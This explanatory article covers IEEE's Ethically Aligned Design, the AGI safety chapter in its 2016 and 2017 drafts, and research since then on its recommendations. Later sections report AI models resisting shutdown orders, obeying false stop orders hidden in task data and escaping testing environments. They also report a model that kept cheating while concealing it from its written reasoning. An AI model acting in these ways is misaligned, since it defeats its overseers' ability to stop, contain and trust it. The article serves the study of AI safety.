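# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its chapter on general and superintelligent AI

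## What Ethically Aligned Design is and the terms it uses

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a guide to the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which include driverless cars, care robots, chatbots and programs for medical diagnosis. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, released public drafts in December 2016 and December 2017 and a First Edition in 2019. Its chapters cover subjects such as personal data, legal liability, human well-being and the place of ethics in engineering degrees. Both drafts, but not the First Edition, also had a chapter on AI that would match or far exceed human abilities and the damage such AI could do if its developers made mistakes.

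### IEEE and the Global Initiative

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a non-profit organisation under New York law. The First Edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* gives its membership as over 420,000 people in more than 160 countries. IEEE runs conferences, publishes research and produces technical standards through a branch called the IEEE Standards Association. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets different companies' products work together, or that sets out how to build or test something safely. Wi-Fi, formally IEEE 802.11, is a familiar example. By 2019 the Association had over 1,900 active standards and over 650 more under development. Its standards traditionally dealt with whether equipment works, is safe and is compatible with other equipment, and ethics was a newer subject for it.

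On 5 April 2016 IEEE announced the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the Standards Association, said that machines were helping people with more and more critical and sensitive tasks, and that designers should therefore give ethics priority. Volunteer committees were to propose standards projects and wording for codes of conduct. Members first met in person that August, at a European AI conference in The Hague. Alan Winfield, who co-chaired one of the committees, welcomed the initiative's international reach. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, a blog post with the same title as the guide, Winfield (2016) wrote that most earlier efforts of this kind had been national.

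The Initiative changed its name twice in its first two years and became the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Its stated mission in 2016 was that "every technologist" should have the education, training and power to put ethical considerations first in design. A year later, "every stakeholder" replaced "every technologist", and the definition now included governments as well as universities and companies. Raja Chatila chaired the Initiative, with Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice chair and John C. Havens as executive director.

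From the first draft on, the Initiative aimed to recommend new IEEE standards as well as produce the guide. The resulting projects are numbered in the 7000s, with a P in front until the work is finished. There were three in December 2016 and fourteen by 2019.

### The three editions

The first draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), appeared on 13 December 2016 as a request for public comment. IEEE credited it to "over one hundred" experts, most of them from North America and Europe. It has 136 numbered pages, though the eight committee chapters fill only 80 of those. They cover:

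- general principles
- embedding values into autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- the safety and beneficence of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence
- personal data
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
- law

The fourth item is the AGI chapter, and it runs to seven pages.

All eight chapters follow much the same format. The committee names an issue, gives some background and then makes a "candidate recommendation", IEEE's term for a proposal that was still open for comment. One issue in the chapter on methods, for example, is that no independent organisation reviews AI products. The background mentions a companion robot whose makers promise that it will watch the buyer's children, though nobody is in a position to approve or limit such a device. The candidate recommendation is an internationally coordinated body that would check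 products against ethical criteria, both at release and as they change afterwards. IEEE counted over eighty issues and candidate recommendations in the whole draft.

Version 2 followed in December 2017, again as a request for comment. By then the Initiative had more than 250 members, and IEEE had added people from countries including China, Japan, Brazil and Iran after readers found the first draft rather Western. Version 2 kept the eight original chapters and added five, on affective computing (systems that respond to human emotion or simulate it), classical ethics, policy, mixed reality and well-being. Its executive summary listed AGI under "Future Technology Concerns", together with autonomous weapons, affective computing and mixed reality. Of those four subjects, only affective computing has a chapter in the First Edition.

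That edition came out in 2019 and has 291 numbered pages and eleven chapters. It opens with a new chapter, "From Principles to Practice", which sets out the conceptual framework. The other ten cover general principles, classical ethics, well-being, affective computing, personal data, research and design methods, sustainable development, embedded values, policy and law. The sustainable development chapter replaced the one on economic and humanitarian issues. The law chapter grew from six pages in Version 1 to 71, about a quarter of the book. IEEE left out the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and mixed reality for what it called "timing reasons".

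| Edition | Date | Contributors, by IEEE's count | Chapters | AGI chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 13 December 2016 | over 100 | 8 | Yes |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | more than 250 | 13 | Yes |
| First Edition | 2019 | more than 1,000 | 11 | No |

The contributor figures probably do not count the same people. In 2017 IEEE listed the Initiative's 250 members separately from the more than 400 people in the standards working groups. The figure of a thousand comes from a resolution of the Standards Association's board, which gives no breakdown. Outside readers are another group, and The Institute (2019), IEEE's magazine for members, reported that thousands of experts gave feedback over three years. None of these totals shows how many people worked on a particular chapter.

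The general principles, which were meant to underpin everything else, also changed. Version 1 had four, on human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. Version 2 added well-being as a fifth. The First Edition has eight: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Safety is not a separate principle in any edition, but it comes up under others. Under human rights, for instance, the 2016 committee asked that systems be verifiably safe and secure for as long as they operate.

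### What standing the text has

*Ethically Aligned Design* is voluntary guidance. It came out of Industry Connections, a programme of the IEEE Standards Association in which people work on ideas together. In the programme's operations manual, IEEE (2023) says that these activities may lead to standards projects but "do not themselves develop IEEE standards".

In both drafts, IEEE wrote in capitals that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". According to other notices near the front, it is also not a code of conduct, a position, a policy statement or a formal report. In Version 2, IEEE attributed the recommendations to "the informed opinions of Committee members" and not to itself. Being listed under a committee meant only that a person belonged to it, and members might not have reached a final consensus on the text. So readers cannot take the AGI chapter as IEEE's view of superintelligence,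 or as the settled view of everyone listed under it.

The First Edition has somewhat more official standing. IEEE dropped the word "candidate" from its recommendations, and the Board of Governors of the Standards Association passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the work to businesses, governments and the public for their consideration. The edition still carries a disclaimer that it expresses its authors' views and not necessarily IEEE's official policy. The AGI chapter appears only in the drafts, so its proposals remained candidate recommendations and the board never endorsed them. IEEE released all three editions, including the drafts, under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use and lets organisations adopt whichever parts they like.

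A published IEEE standard is voluntary too, unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. It differs from the guide in its content and its approval process. IEEE (2023) requires a draft standard to receive at least 75 percent approval in a formal vote. Under IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no single interest, such as producers, may make up more than a third of the voters.

IEEE defines a standard in the strict sense as a document "with mandatory requirements". Anyone who claims to conform must meet those requirements, and an assessor can check whether they do. IEEE also publishes two less strict kinds of document through the same process, called recommended practices and guides. *Ethically Aligned Design* never went through that process, so it is a guide only in the everyday sense of the word.

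The First Edition's principle on transparency states that "the basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." It doesn't specify who must be able to discover the basis, how much detail they need or how soon they should get it. Someone has to settle those points before anyone can test a product against the principle, and the committee behind the general principles inspired a separate standards project on transparency, P7001. Several of the guide's principles use "shall", which can mislead readers because standards writers reserve that verb for requirements, and it has no such force in the guide.

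### A/IS, AGI, ASI and catastrophic risk

IEEE prefers the term A/IS, short for autonomous and intelligent systems, to "AI". Version 1 used AI/AS, for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, and IEEE switched in Version 2. It argued then that people don't need the term "artificial intelligence" to discuss technologies that extend human intelligence or are used in robots, and that the new phrase covers several fields, including machine learning and robotics. By 2019, its stated reason was that "AI" is vague.

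IEEE conceded that "intelligence" and "autonomy" are also hard to define, and offered working definitions. An intelligent system uses algorithms and data to address complex problems, and can improve by evaluating its earlier decisions. An autonomous system can carry out its tasks in a given domain even when conditions there change. By these definitions, a spam filter that learns from its mistakes would count as intelligent, and a warehouse robot that finds its way around a fallen box would count as autonomous. Such broad definitions suit a guide meant to apply to as many products as possible, but they put the spam filter in the same category as a machine more intelligent than its makers, which is the kind of system the AGI chapter is about.

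Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that perform comparably to humans on intellectual tasks in general, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means systems much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. The chapter in Version 1 introduces AGI quite loosely, as a name that people sometimes give to "future highly capable AI systems". It treats capability as a matter of degree. A system becomes more capable as it can optimise more complex objective functions (the measures of success that developers set for it to maximise), with more autonomy and in a wider variety of domains. The chapter's central claim is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as capability rises. If that is right, the danger grows gradually, and developers have reason to act on it without first agreeing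 on whether a given system counts as AGI.

The chapter's title pairs safety with "beneficence", an old ethical term for doing good. The committee thought that highly capable AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did and bring unprecedented prosperity. It did not think a good outcome was guaranteed, because small defects in a system's design or training, or mistaken assumptions behind it, could have very large effects once the system was capable enough.

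Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or humanity, including loss of control over very capable AI. Most of the guide covers other kinds of harm. In its statement of purpose for the First Edition, IEEE listed harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, adverse economic impacts, risks to the security of critical infrastructure, and possible long-term effects on societal well-being. The list does not include loss of control over an AI system, though some of the harms it does include could become catastrophic, most obviously an attack on critical infrastructure.

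This history raises the questions of how the AGI chapter changed between 2016 and 2017, why it was gone by 2019, and how much of its concern with catastrophic risk reached the 7000-series standards. That concern is most likely to appear in IEEE 7009, which covers fail-safe design, meaning mechanisms that bring a system to a safe state when something goes wrong.

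## Who wrote the AGI chapter and how drafts were made

A separate committee of volunteers wrote each chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the AGI committee was the smallest. IEEE listed its six members at the back of Version 1. The committees on autonomous weapons and on economic and humanitarian issues had nine each, and the one on embedding values had 25. Most of the AGI committee belonged to the small research community that studies how very capable AI could go wrong, and the chapter draws mainly on that community's literature.

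### The committee

In December 2016 the six members were:

- Malo Bourgon (co-chair), chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe
- Richard Mallah (co-chair), director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and director of advanced analytics at a software company, Cambridge Semantics
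- Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley
- Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell University
- Carrick Flynn, a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed
- Roman Yampolskiy, an associate professor at the University of Louisville and director of its Cyber Security Laboratory

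IEEE wrote that AGI "raises concerns about control leakage, value alignment, and system self-improvement". Roughly, these are worries that people might lose control of a system, that its aims might not match theirs, and that it might make itself more capable. Bourgon, Mallah and Flynn worked for organisations that existed largely to study such dangers, and Christiano and Yampolskiy had published on them. Selman came from mainstream AI research. None of the six worked at a large AI laboratory, although much of the chapter advises teams that build AI.

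Bourgon's job at MIRI was mainly administrative. The Future of Life Institute (2019) described it as overseeing day-to-day operations and programme activities. Mallah had a more central role in the IEEE project. According to his Future of Life Institute staff profile, *Richard Mallah*, he joined the Initiative's founding team in December 2015, four months before the public launch. A year later he sat on its fifteen-person executive committee and chaired the committee on autonomous weapons.

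People from the same community also served on the Initiative's other committees, so the AGI committee wasn't an isolated group that the rest of the Initiative had overlooked. Bourgon was also on the committee on embedding values, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The committee on general principles included Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, all from Cambridge centres that study the future of AI or threats to humanity's survival. In the acknowledgements to Version 1, IEEE thanked MIRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, among others, for their "seminal efforts" on AI ethics.

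The Future of Life Institute still described Bourgon as co-chair in January 2019, the year IEEE published the First Edition without the chapter.

### From telephone calls to a published draft

The first informal discussions took place in late 2015, before the Initiative had a public name, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a set of slides by Adam Newman, a senior director at the Standards Association. After the launch in April 2016, the committees had about eight months to write and publish a draft. Winfield recalled that they met mostly by telephone and that the timetable was "very demanding", and gave much of the credit for meeting it to the executive director, John Havens.

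The members first met in person at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in The Hague from 29 August to 2 September 2016. *ECAI 2016; First call for papers* (Dignum, 2015) had announced the conference's theme as "AI for human values". Virginia Dignum co-chaired the conference and sat on the Initiative's executive committee, which may explain why the members met there.

The important part of the meeting for the AGI chapter was a workshop on general AI and superintelligence. Bourgon moderated it, as MIRI (2016) reported in its September newsletter. After the draft came out, a Cambridge researcher wrote in an online forum discussion that the workshop had worked on the section and endorsed it. He said that several people who were not on the committee's list had taken part, including himself, Price and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute.

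If his account is right, at least nine people were involved in the chapter. The three additional people don't broaden the range of opinion much, because they all came from institutes that study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Their endorsement was therefore a check by knowledgeable colleagues, and is little evidence of how engineers elsewhere in IEEE would have received the text.

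The workshop also cannot have approved the final wording. The committee cited a blog post that Christiano published on 15 October 2016 and was still looking up web pages on 10 November, so some of the writing, or at least the referencing, continued for ten weeks after the workshop in The Hague. IEEE's published account does not show who drafted which passage or whether the workshop's participants saw the chapter again before its release.

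IEEE then put the eight chapters together, and its general counsel, Eileen Lach, read the whole draft. In its account of the preparation, IEEE describes an "open, collaborative and consensus building approach" and mentions no vote on any chapter. Small slips suggest that the last stage was rushed. The copyright notice still reads "Published Month 20xx", and the numbering of the AGI chapter's notes jumps from 38 to 40. The draft came out fifteen weeks after the meeting in The Hague.

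### Comments and revision

Winfield compared IEEE's request for input on Version 1 to the "requests for comments" engineers used to work out the internet's technical rules, and stressed that the document was "not set in stone".

Readers had nearly twelve weeks, until 6 March 2017, to email comments. More than two hundred pages of feedback arrived by the deadline, by IEEE's count. IEEE promised to publish the comments by 10 April and to have committee members consider them at a meeting at the University of Texas at Austin on 5 and 6 June. It handled the comments on Version 2 in much the same way a year later, posting them with only the font and spacing standardised before the committees reviewed them.

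Publishing the comments let outsiders compare the criticism with the next draft. Committees didn't have to accept any of the criticism, since IEEE had promised only to consider comments for "potential inclusion".

At least some of the people who revised the text had also written it. MIRI (2017) reported in its July newsletter that Bourgon had moderated an IEEE workshop to revise a section of *Ethically Aligned Design*. MIRI did not name the section or the place, but the date fits the Austin meeting and the section was very probably the AGI chapter. If so, Bourgon co-chaired the committee, ran the workshop on the first draft and ran the session that dealt with criticism of it. This is common in volunteer work, where few people have the time or the background, but it meant that critics had to persuade the chapter's own authors.

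In principle, they could have joined, since Winfield invited anyone who cared about the issues and could contribute to get in touch, and even to propose a new committee if a whole area of concern was missing. The Initiative grew quickly in 2017. In June, the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) gave October as the expected date for Version 2, but IEEE published it in December. By then the draft had over 120 issues and candidate recommendations.

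### The literature behind the chapter

The AGI committee cited sources far more heavily than the other committees did. Its seven-page chapter has 30 of the 63 end notes in Version 1, while the law committee's has none. Counting end notes somewhat understates the other committees' sourcing, because they put reading lists in the body of their chapters, but the AGI chapter still looks more like an academic paper than the other chapters do.

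Eighteen of the thirty notes refer to works by four people, sometimes with co-authors. Seven refer to works by Bostrom, five of them to a single book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Another seven refer to works by Christiano or Yampolskiy, both members of the committee, and four to works by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. Most of the rest refer to other papers on AI safety or are incidental, such as three references to Wikipedia articles on programming.

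The committee took its general argument for worrying about very capable AI from the older works. It cited *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" for the claims that a system with a badly specified objective could behave in ways its makers never wanted, and that the arrival of very capable AI might go well or badly, depending on what the AI community did.

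The committee took the idea of convergent instrumental subgoals from Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. These are intermediate aims that would help a system with almost any final goal. For example, a program whose only goal is to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone switched it off. If it were sufficiently capable, it might therefore try to acquire computers and stay switched on, although nobody had asked it to do either. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that capable systems would probably behave like this unless their objectives specifically discouraged it.

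"Corrigibility" (2015), by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, deals with the resulting problem of how to build a system that will let its developers switch it off or change it, even if it has a reason to avoid being switched off. The committee took its definition of a corrigible system from that paper.

The committee also drew on newer work about methods that engineers were already using. The main example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others. It describes failures that could arise in machine learning, where a system learns from data or experience and developers don't write out every rule. A system that learns from rewards might tamper with the reward signal, perform well in training but fail when conditions change, or do damage while trying out new actions. Of the seventeen distinct research works in the notes, ten date from 2015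 or 2016.

This mixture helped the chapter's case. The arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro concern systems that didn't exist in 2016, and they depend on assumptions about how such systems would pursue goals. Problems like a robot breaking something while learning to clean a room don't depend on those assumptions, so an engineer who thought superintelligence was fantasy could still accept them as real. The committee proposed that teams work on both. But the chapter moves from today's methods to resource-seeking machines within a single paragraph, and an engineer could accept everything Amodei and colleagues wrote about those methods without accepting that such machines would follow.

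The committee cited nobody who disagreed with it, though many AI researchers in 2016 thought that superintelligence was too remote to plan for, or doubted that a highly intelligent machine would seek resources at all. Seven pages of recommendations left little room for a debate, but readers new to the subject would not have learned from the references that there was one.

### A specialist group in a large professional body

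The Cambridge researcher who described the workshop was pleased with the outcome. He thought it important that a major IEEE publication had included a good section on long-term AI safety, and was confident that the section would otherwise have been terrible. He had worked on it, so he was not a neutral judge, and nobody can check what a different committee would have written. He was probably right that expertise mattered, since few people had spent years on these questions by 2016, but not all of those people were on the AGI committee. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the papers in the notes, was on the weapons committee and could presumably have helped to write a competent chapter without MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

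Another participant in the same forum credited the result mostly to "showing up", which seems a fair description of the method. With some telephone calls and a workshop, a handful of volunteers could put the arguments of *Superintelligence* into a document that carried IEEE's name. They didn't need to persuade a majority of IEEE's members, or even of the Initiative's.

A formal standard would have been much harder to write this way, because IEEE's voting rules would have forced the group to bargain with people who had other priorities. Bargaining might have weakened the recommendations, but it might also have exposed vague ones, because voters who expect to follow a rule have a reason to ask what they would have to do.

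IEEE could be this open because it accepted no responsibility for the views it received. It also warned readers that the views in Version 1 did not necessarily reflect those of the volunteers' universities or organisations, and should not be taken as an endorsement by these institutions. So the chapter did not formally commit IEEE, MIRI, Cornell or the Future of Life Institute to its views. A company could ignore it without violating any IEEE policy, and IEEE could drop it from a later edition without reversing a position.

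## The technical safety recommendations of 2016

The AGI committee's technical advice takes up three pages of Version 1 and covers two issues. The first, which is the chapter's central claim, is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. The second is that safety may be very hard to add late in development. Under the first issue, the committee gave AI teams five research goals, and it added two more in 2017.

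### Why mistakes matter more in capable systems

A system's objective, the formula that scores its results, may leave out things people care about, and a system can also learn the wrong lessons from a good formula. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the first four problems below with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Misspecified objectives. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if that is quicker, because the formula gives the vase no value.
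- Control of the reward channel. Some systems learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. A robot that gets its reward for seeing no mess could switch off its camera.
- Distributional shift. Conditions in use may differ from those in training. Cleaning methods that a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.
- Unsafe exploration. A robot has to experiment in order to learn how to mop, but it shouldn't find out what happens when it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
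- Convergent instrumental subgoals. The theorem-proving program described earlier, which might seek more computers and try to stay switched on, is an example.

The committee thought all of these problems would probably be more severe in more capable systems. One reason is that people give such systems more to do. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a speech system, which only gives its output to a person, can do little harm compared with a machine that controls an industrial process. Another reason is that a capable system may discover flaws that a weaker one would miss, such as a robot working out that it can hide a mess instead of cleaning it up.

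But a more capable system may also better understand what its developers meant. A cleverer robot might realise that nobody wants a broken vase, though whether it acted on this would depend on its training. So failures could become rarer as systems improve while each one does more damage, and the committee did not separate these two effects.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has come to share the committee's view of the damage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked "growing risks" to growing capability. The company had just experienced a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had early evidence that its next model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

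The committee advised putting much more effort into safety research as capabilities grow. It also wanted teams to adopt a "safety mindset", a term adapted from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had described how security specialists habitually look for ways to make things fail. The comparison with security is a good one, because a system that searches for high scores can find gaps in its objective much as an attacker finds gaps in a system's defenses.

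The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* formally ties precautions to a model's capability. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The committee wanted teams to start earlier, by designing systems to avoid the problems before they were capable enough to have them.

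### Concrete safety problems

The committee asked all AI research teams, not just safety specialists, to work on problems like those of the cleaning robot. Amodei and colleagues had argued for such work without invoking superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

The committee also recommended *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), which describes a hypothetical system that plans a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its developers might disapprove of a plan to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but badly damage the biosphere. It is easy to tell a person to find a cure "without doing anything drastic", but very hard to write that condition as a formula.

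Amodei and colleagues pointed out a problem with the obvious approach of penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. If *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start and *s*ᵢ is its state now, the penalty could be the distance between them, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀). The robot would then avoid breaking the vase, but it would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room.

A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Developers then have to define "nothing", which is difficult if the robot is carrying a heavy box that it would drop if it stopped acting. Penalising a robot's influence also has problems. One standard measure counts how many distinct outcomes a system can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes has very little influence, because it has only two outcomes.

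By 2026 some of these problems, once thought experiments, appeared in company safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on assessing "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in the company's new model. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. Developers can now measure it in real systems, but they have not eliminated it.

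### Transparency

The committee wanted human operators to be able to understand how an AI system reasons. It asked teams to share debugging tools. It also asked them to learn enough about how and why a system works to be sure that it would avoid the failures above, even if its capabilities rose rapidly or it moved from a small test environment to "a large world". The second request is far more demanding, since a tool can show what a system did in one case without explaining what it would do in another.

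Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives developers a source of information that the committee did not mention. People or monitoring programs can read this reasoning for signs of trouble, but training can easily make it less useful for that purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

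Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's report. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

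So if a model's written reasoning contains no sign of cheating, the model may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped writing about it. This was a small run that Google did not use for any product, and the figures may not carry over to larger runs. But even before the penalty had much effect, the model left about one in nine cases of cheating out of its written reasoning. Written reasoning helps people catch some bad behaviour, but it falls well short of giving them the understanding the committee asked for.

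### Contained test environments

The committee asked teams to develop and share test environments, where developers can observe how a system behaves, and "boxes" that keep the system from affecting anything outside. Teams could then study potentially unsafe systems without putting anyone else at risk.

In 2017, researchers released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a shared set of small simulated worlds for testing how algorithms handle side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift, safe exploration and other problems. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at earning the reward visible to them. As the researchers had expected, the algorithms did poorly on a separate measure of what the designers wanted, because neither had a mechanism for dealing with such problems.

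Boxing has proved harder to get right. The committee could cite only "preliminary work" on it in 2016, and ten years later it is standard practice at OpenAI but still unreliable. OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a November EconoTimes report. The company now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers by trying to escape. It does not claim that the barriers are impossible to breach. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped testing environments.

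### Graceful failure

A system fails gracefully if it limits the damage when something goes wrong. A driverless car with mud on its camera might slow down and stop instead of guessing where the road is. The committee wanted systems to fail gracefully when faced with hostile inputs, unfamiliar data, a large change of context or an unexpected jump in their own capabilities.

The car can only stop if it detects the problem. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about silent failures, in which a system makes a bad decision without any sign that something is unusual. The committee therefore cited research on detecting rare anomalies in data. It is less clear that these methods would help with a jump in capability, because the system itself is then unfamiliar and its data may look normal.

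Hostile inputs and changes of context still cause trouble. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on programming work. They hid a false order to stop in files or query results the models would read, as an attacker might, and six of the seven obeyed it at least once in 32 attempts. Stopping does little harm when a model is fixing code, but it could do a lot when the model is keeping a hospital's records available.

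The researchers also gave the models genuine orders to stop. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks and in 11.7 percent on another. Both sets were computer work, so the context changed much less than it would in the move the committee described, from a test environment to a large world.

### Corrigibility

The last of the five goals was corrigibility. The committee defined a corrigible system as one that operators can shut down or modify, and that helps them do so or at least does not resist. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set stricter conditions for a hypothetical system with a shutdown button. The system must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed or to get it pressed. Any systems it builds must shut down as well. Otherwise, it should pursue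 its normal objective.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A system that expects 10 points for finishing its task and none for being shut down has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If its developers offer 12 points for shutdown, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to alarm someone into pressing it. If both outcomes are worth 10 points, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all their conditions, and called the problem "wide-open".

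Theorists have made some progress since, mostly by adding assumptions or weakening the requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves corrigibility in a formal game where a human can switch off an AI agent. It also bounds the probability of a violation over longer periods, provided the agent's errors in learning its values and planning its actions are small enough. Applying this result to a real model would require showing that its errors are that small.

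An older line of work considers an AI that aims to do what its human wants but is unsure what that is. Such an AI has a reason to accept shutdown, since the human may know better. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this assumes the AI is already trying to serve the human, and that getting an AI to do so is a difficult unsolved problem.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the task to ensuring that an agent does not try to prevent requests to shut down in specified circumstances. The agent may encourage such requests, because people might welcome that if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This requirement is closer to the committee's "at least do not resist" than to the full list from 2015.

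Biyani and colleagues tested whether current models obey an order to stop. They inserted the order into recorded programming sessions, for example as a notice that the task had been cancelled or that an emergency needed the computers. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Over 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of standard tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from developers' real work. In the real sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

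The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. The table gives their results for the second set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without check | Obeyed a false order hidden in task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
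| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The false orders also came without a signature check, so the last two columns are best read together. Models that usually obeyed real orders also tended to obey false ones. The committee's definition refers to "the operators" but leaves open how a system should recognise them, which proved to be a large part of the problem. A signature check helped most models a great deal.

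The failures are weak evidence for the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, which fits the argument that an unfinished task gives a system a reason to keep running. Others wrote that the order looked suspicious, or gave no reason. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because of a spending limit, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". That reads more like a misunderstanding than self-preservation.

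The tests also cover only the simplest of the 2015 conditions, whether a model stops when told to. They provide little evidence about whether a model would disable a shutdown button in advance. They don't show resistance rising with capability either, since Qwen 3.8 27B, which did worst with the signature check, is a fairly small model. But the seven models come from different companies that train them differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

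### Why safety is hard to add late

The committee began its second issue with natural selection. Evolution kept whatever worked, and the brains it produced are intelligent but very difficult to understand. Reworking a brain so that people could trust it with great resources and unchecked power "would be quite an engineering feat", the committee wrote. It thought AI systems built by brute-force search might be just as hard to align with their operators' interests. At the other extreme, it imagined perfectly rational and understandable AI.

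The committee thought real systems would come from a mixture of human design and hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve the score. Its example of hill climbing was gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. The leading AI models of 2026 are very large neural networks, so they are closer to the brain than to a machine that people can understand.

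The comparison with evolution leaves out that developers can choose what to select for. Nobody steered evolution towards trustworthy brains, but people bred tame dogs from wolves without understanding either animal's brain. AI developers can similarly reward good behaviour, but only behaviour they can observe. The Google run shows what may happen when they can't observe it.

The committee then turned to the programming language C. C stores a piece of text as a row of characters followed by a zero that marks the end. Some other languages store the length first. C's designers chose the zero because it saved memory and made for elegant code, according to the committee, and so left programs open to an attack called a buffer overflow. Two lines of C are enough to show it:

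```
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes of memory for a name. The second copies in whatever the user typed until it reaches the zero. "Bartholomew" has eleven letters, and the zero makes twelve, so the last four bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can choose a longer input that changes what the program does next, and may be able to take control of it.

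The committee wrote that this long-lasting vulnerability "could perhaps have been avoided" if C's designers had considered security. The "perhaps" is necessary because storing the name's length would not prevent an overflow by itself. The program would still have to compare that length with the space available, and C does not make such checks automatically. Programs can also overflow a buffer with data other than text. The committee's main point still holds, because so much software came to depend on C's way of storing text that nobody could easily change it.

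The analogy fits trained networks only partly, because in one respect they are harder to fix late than C programs. A programmer who finds the fault above can add a length check, but a network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand, and there may be no single place to make the repair.

In another respect they are easier, because developers often replace their models and a new model does not have to keep the old one's weights. Developers can change the data or the rewards and train again. Google's comparable run suggests that changing the training set-up was enough to avoid the loss of openness, without repairing the affected model.

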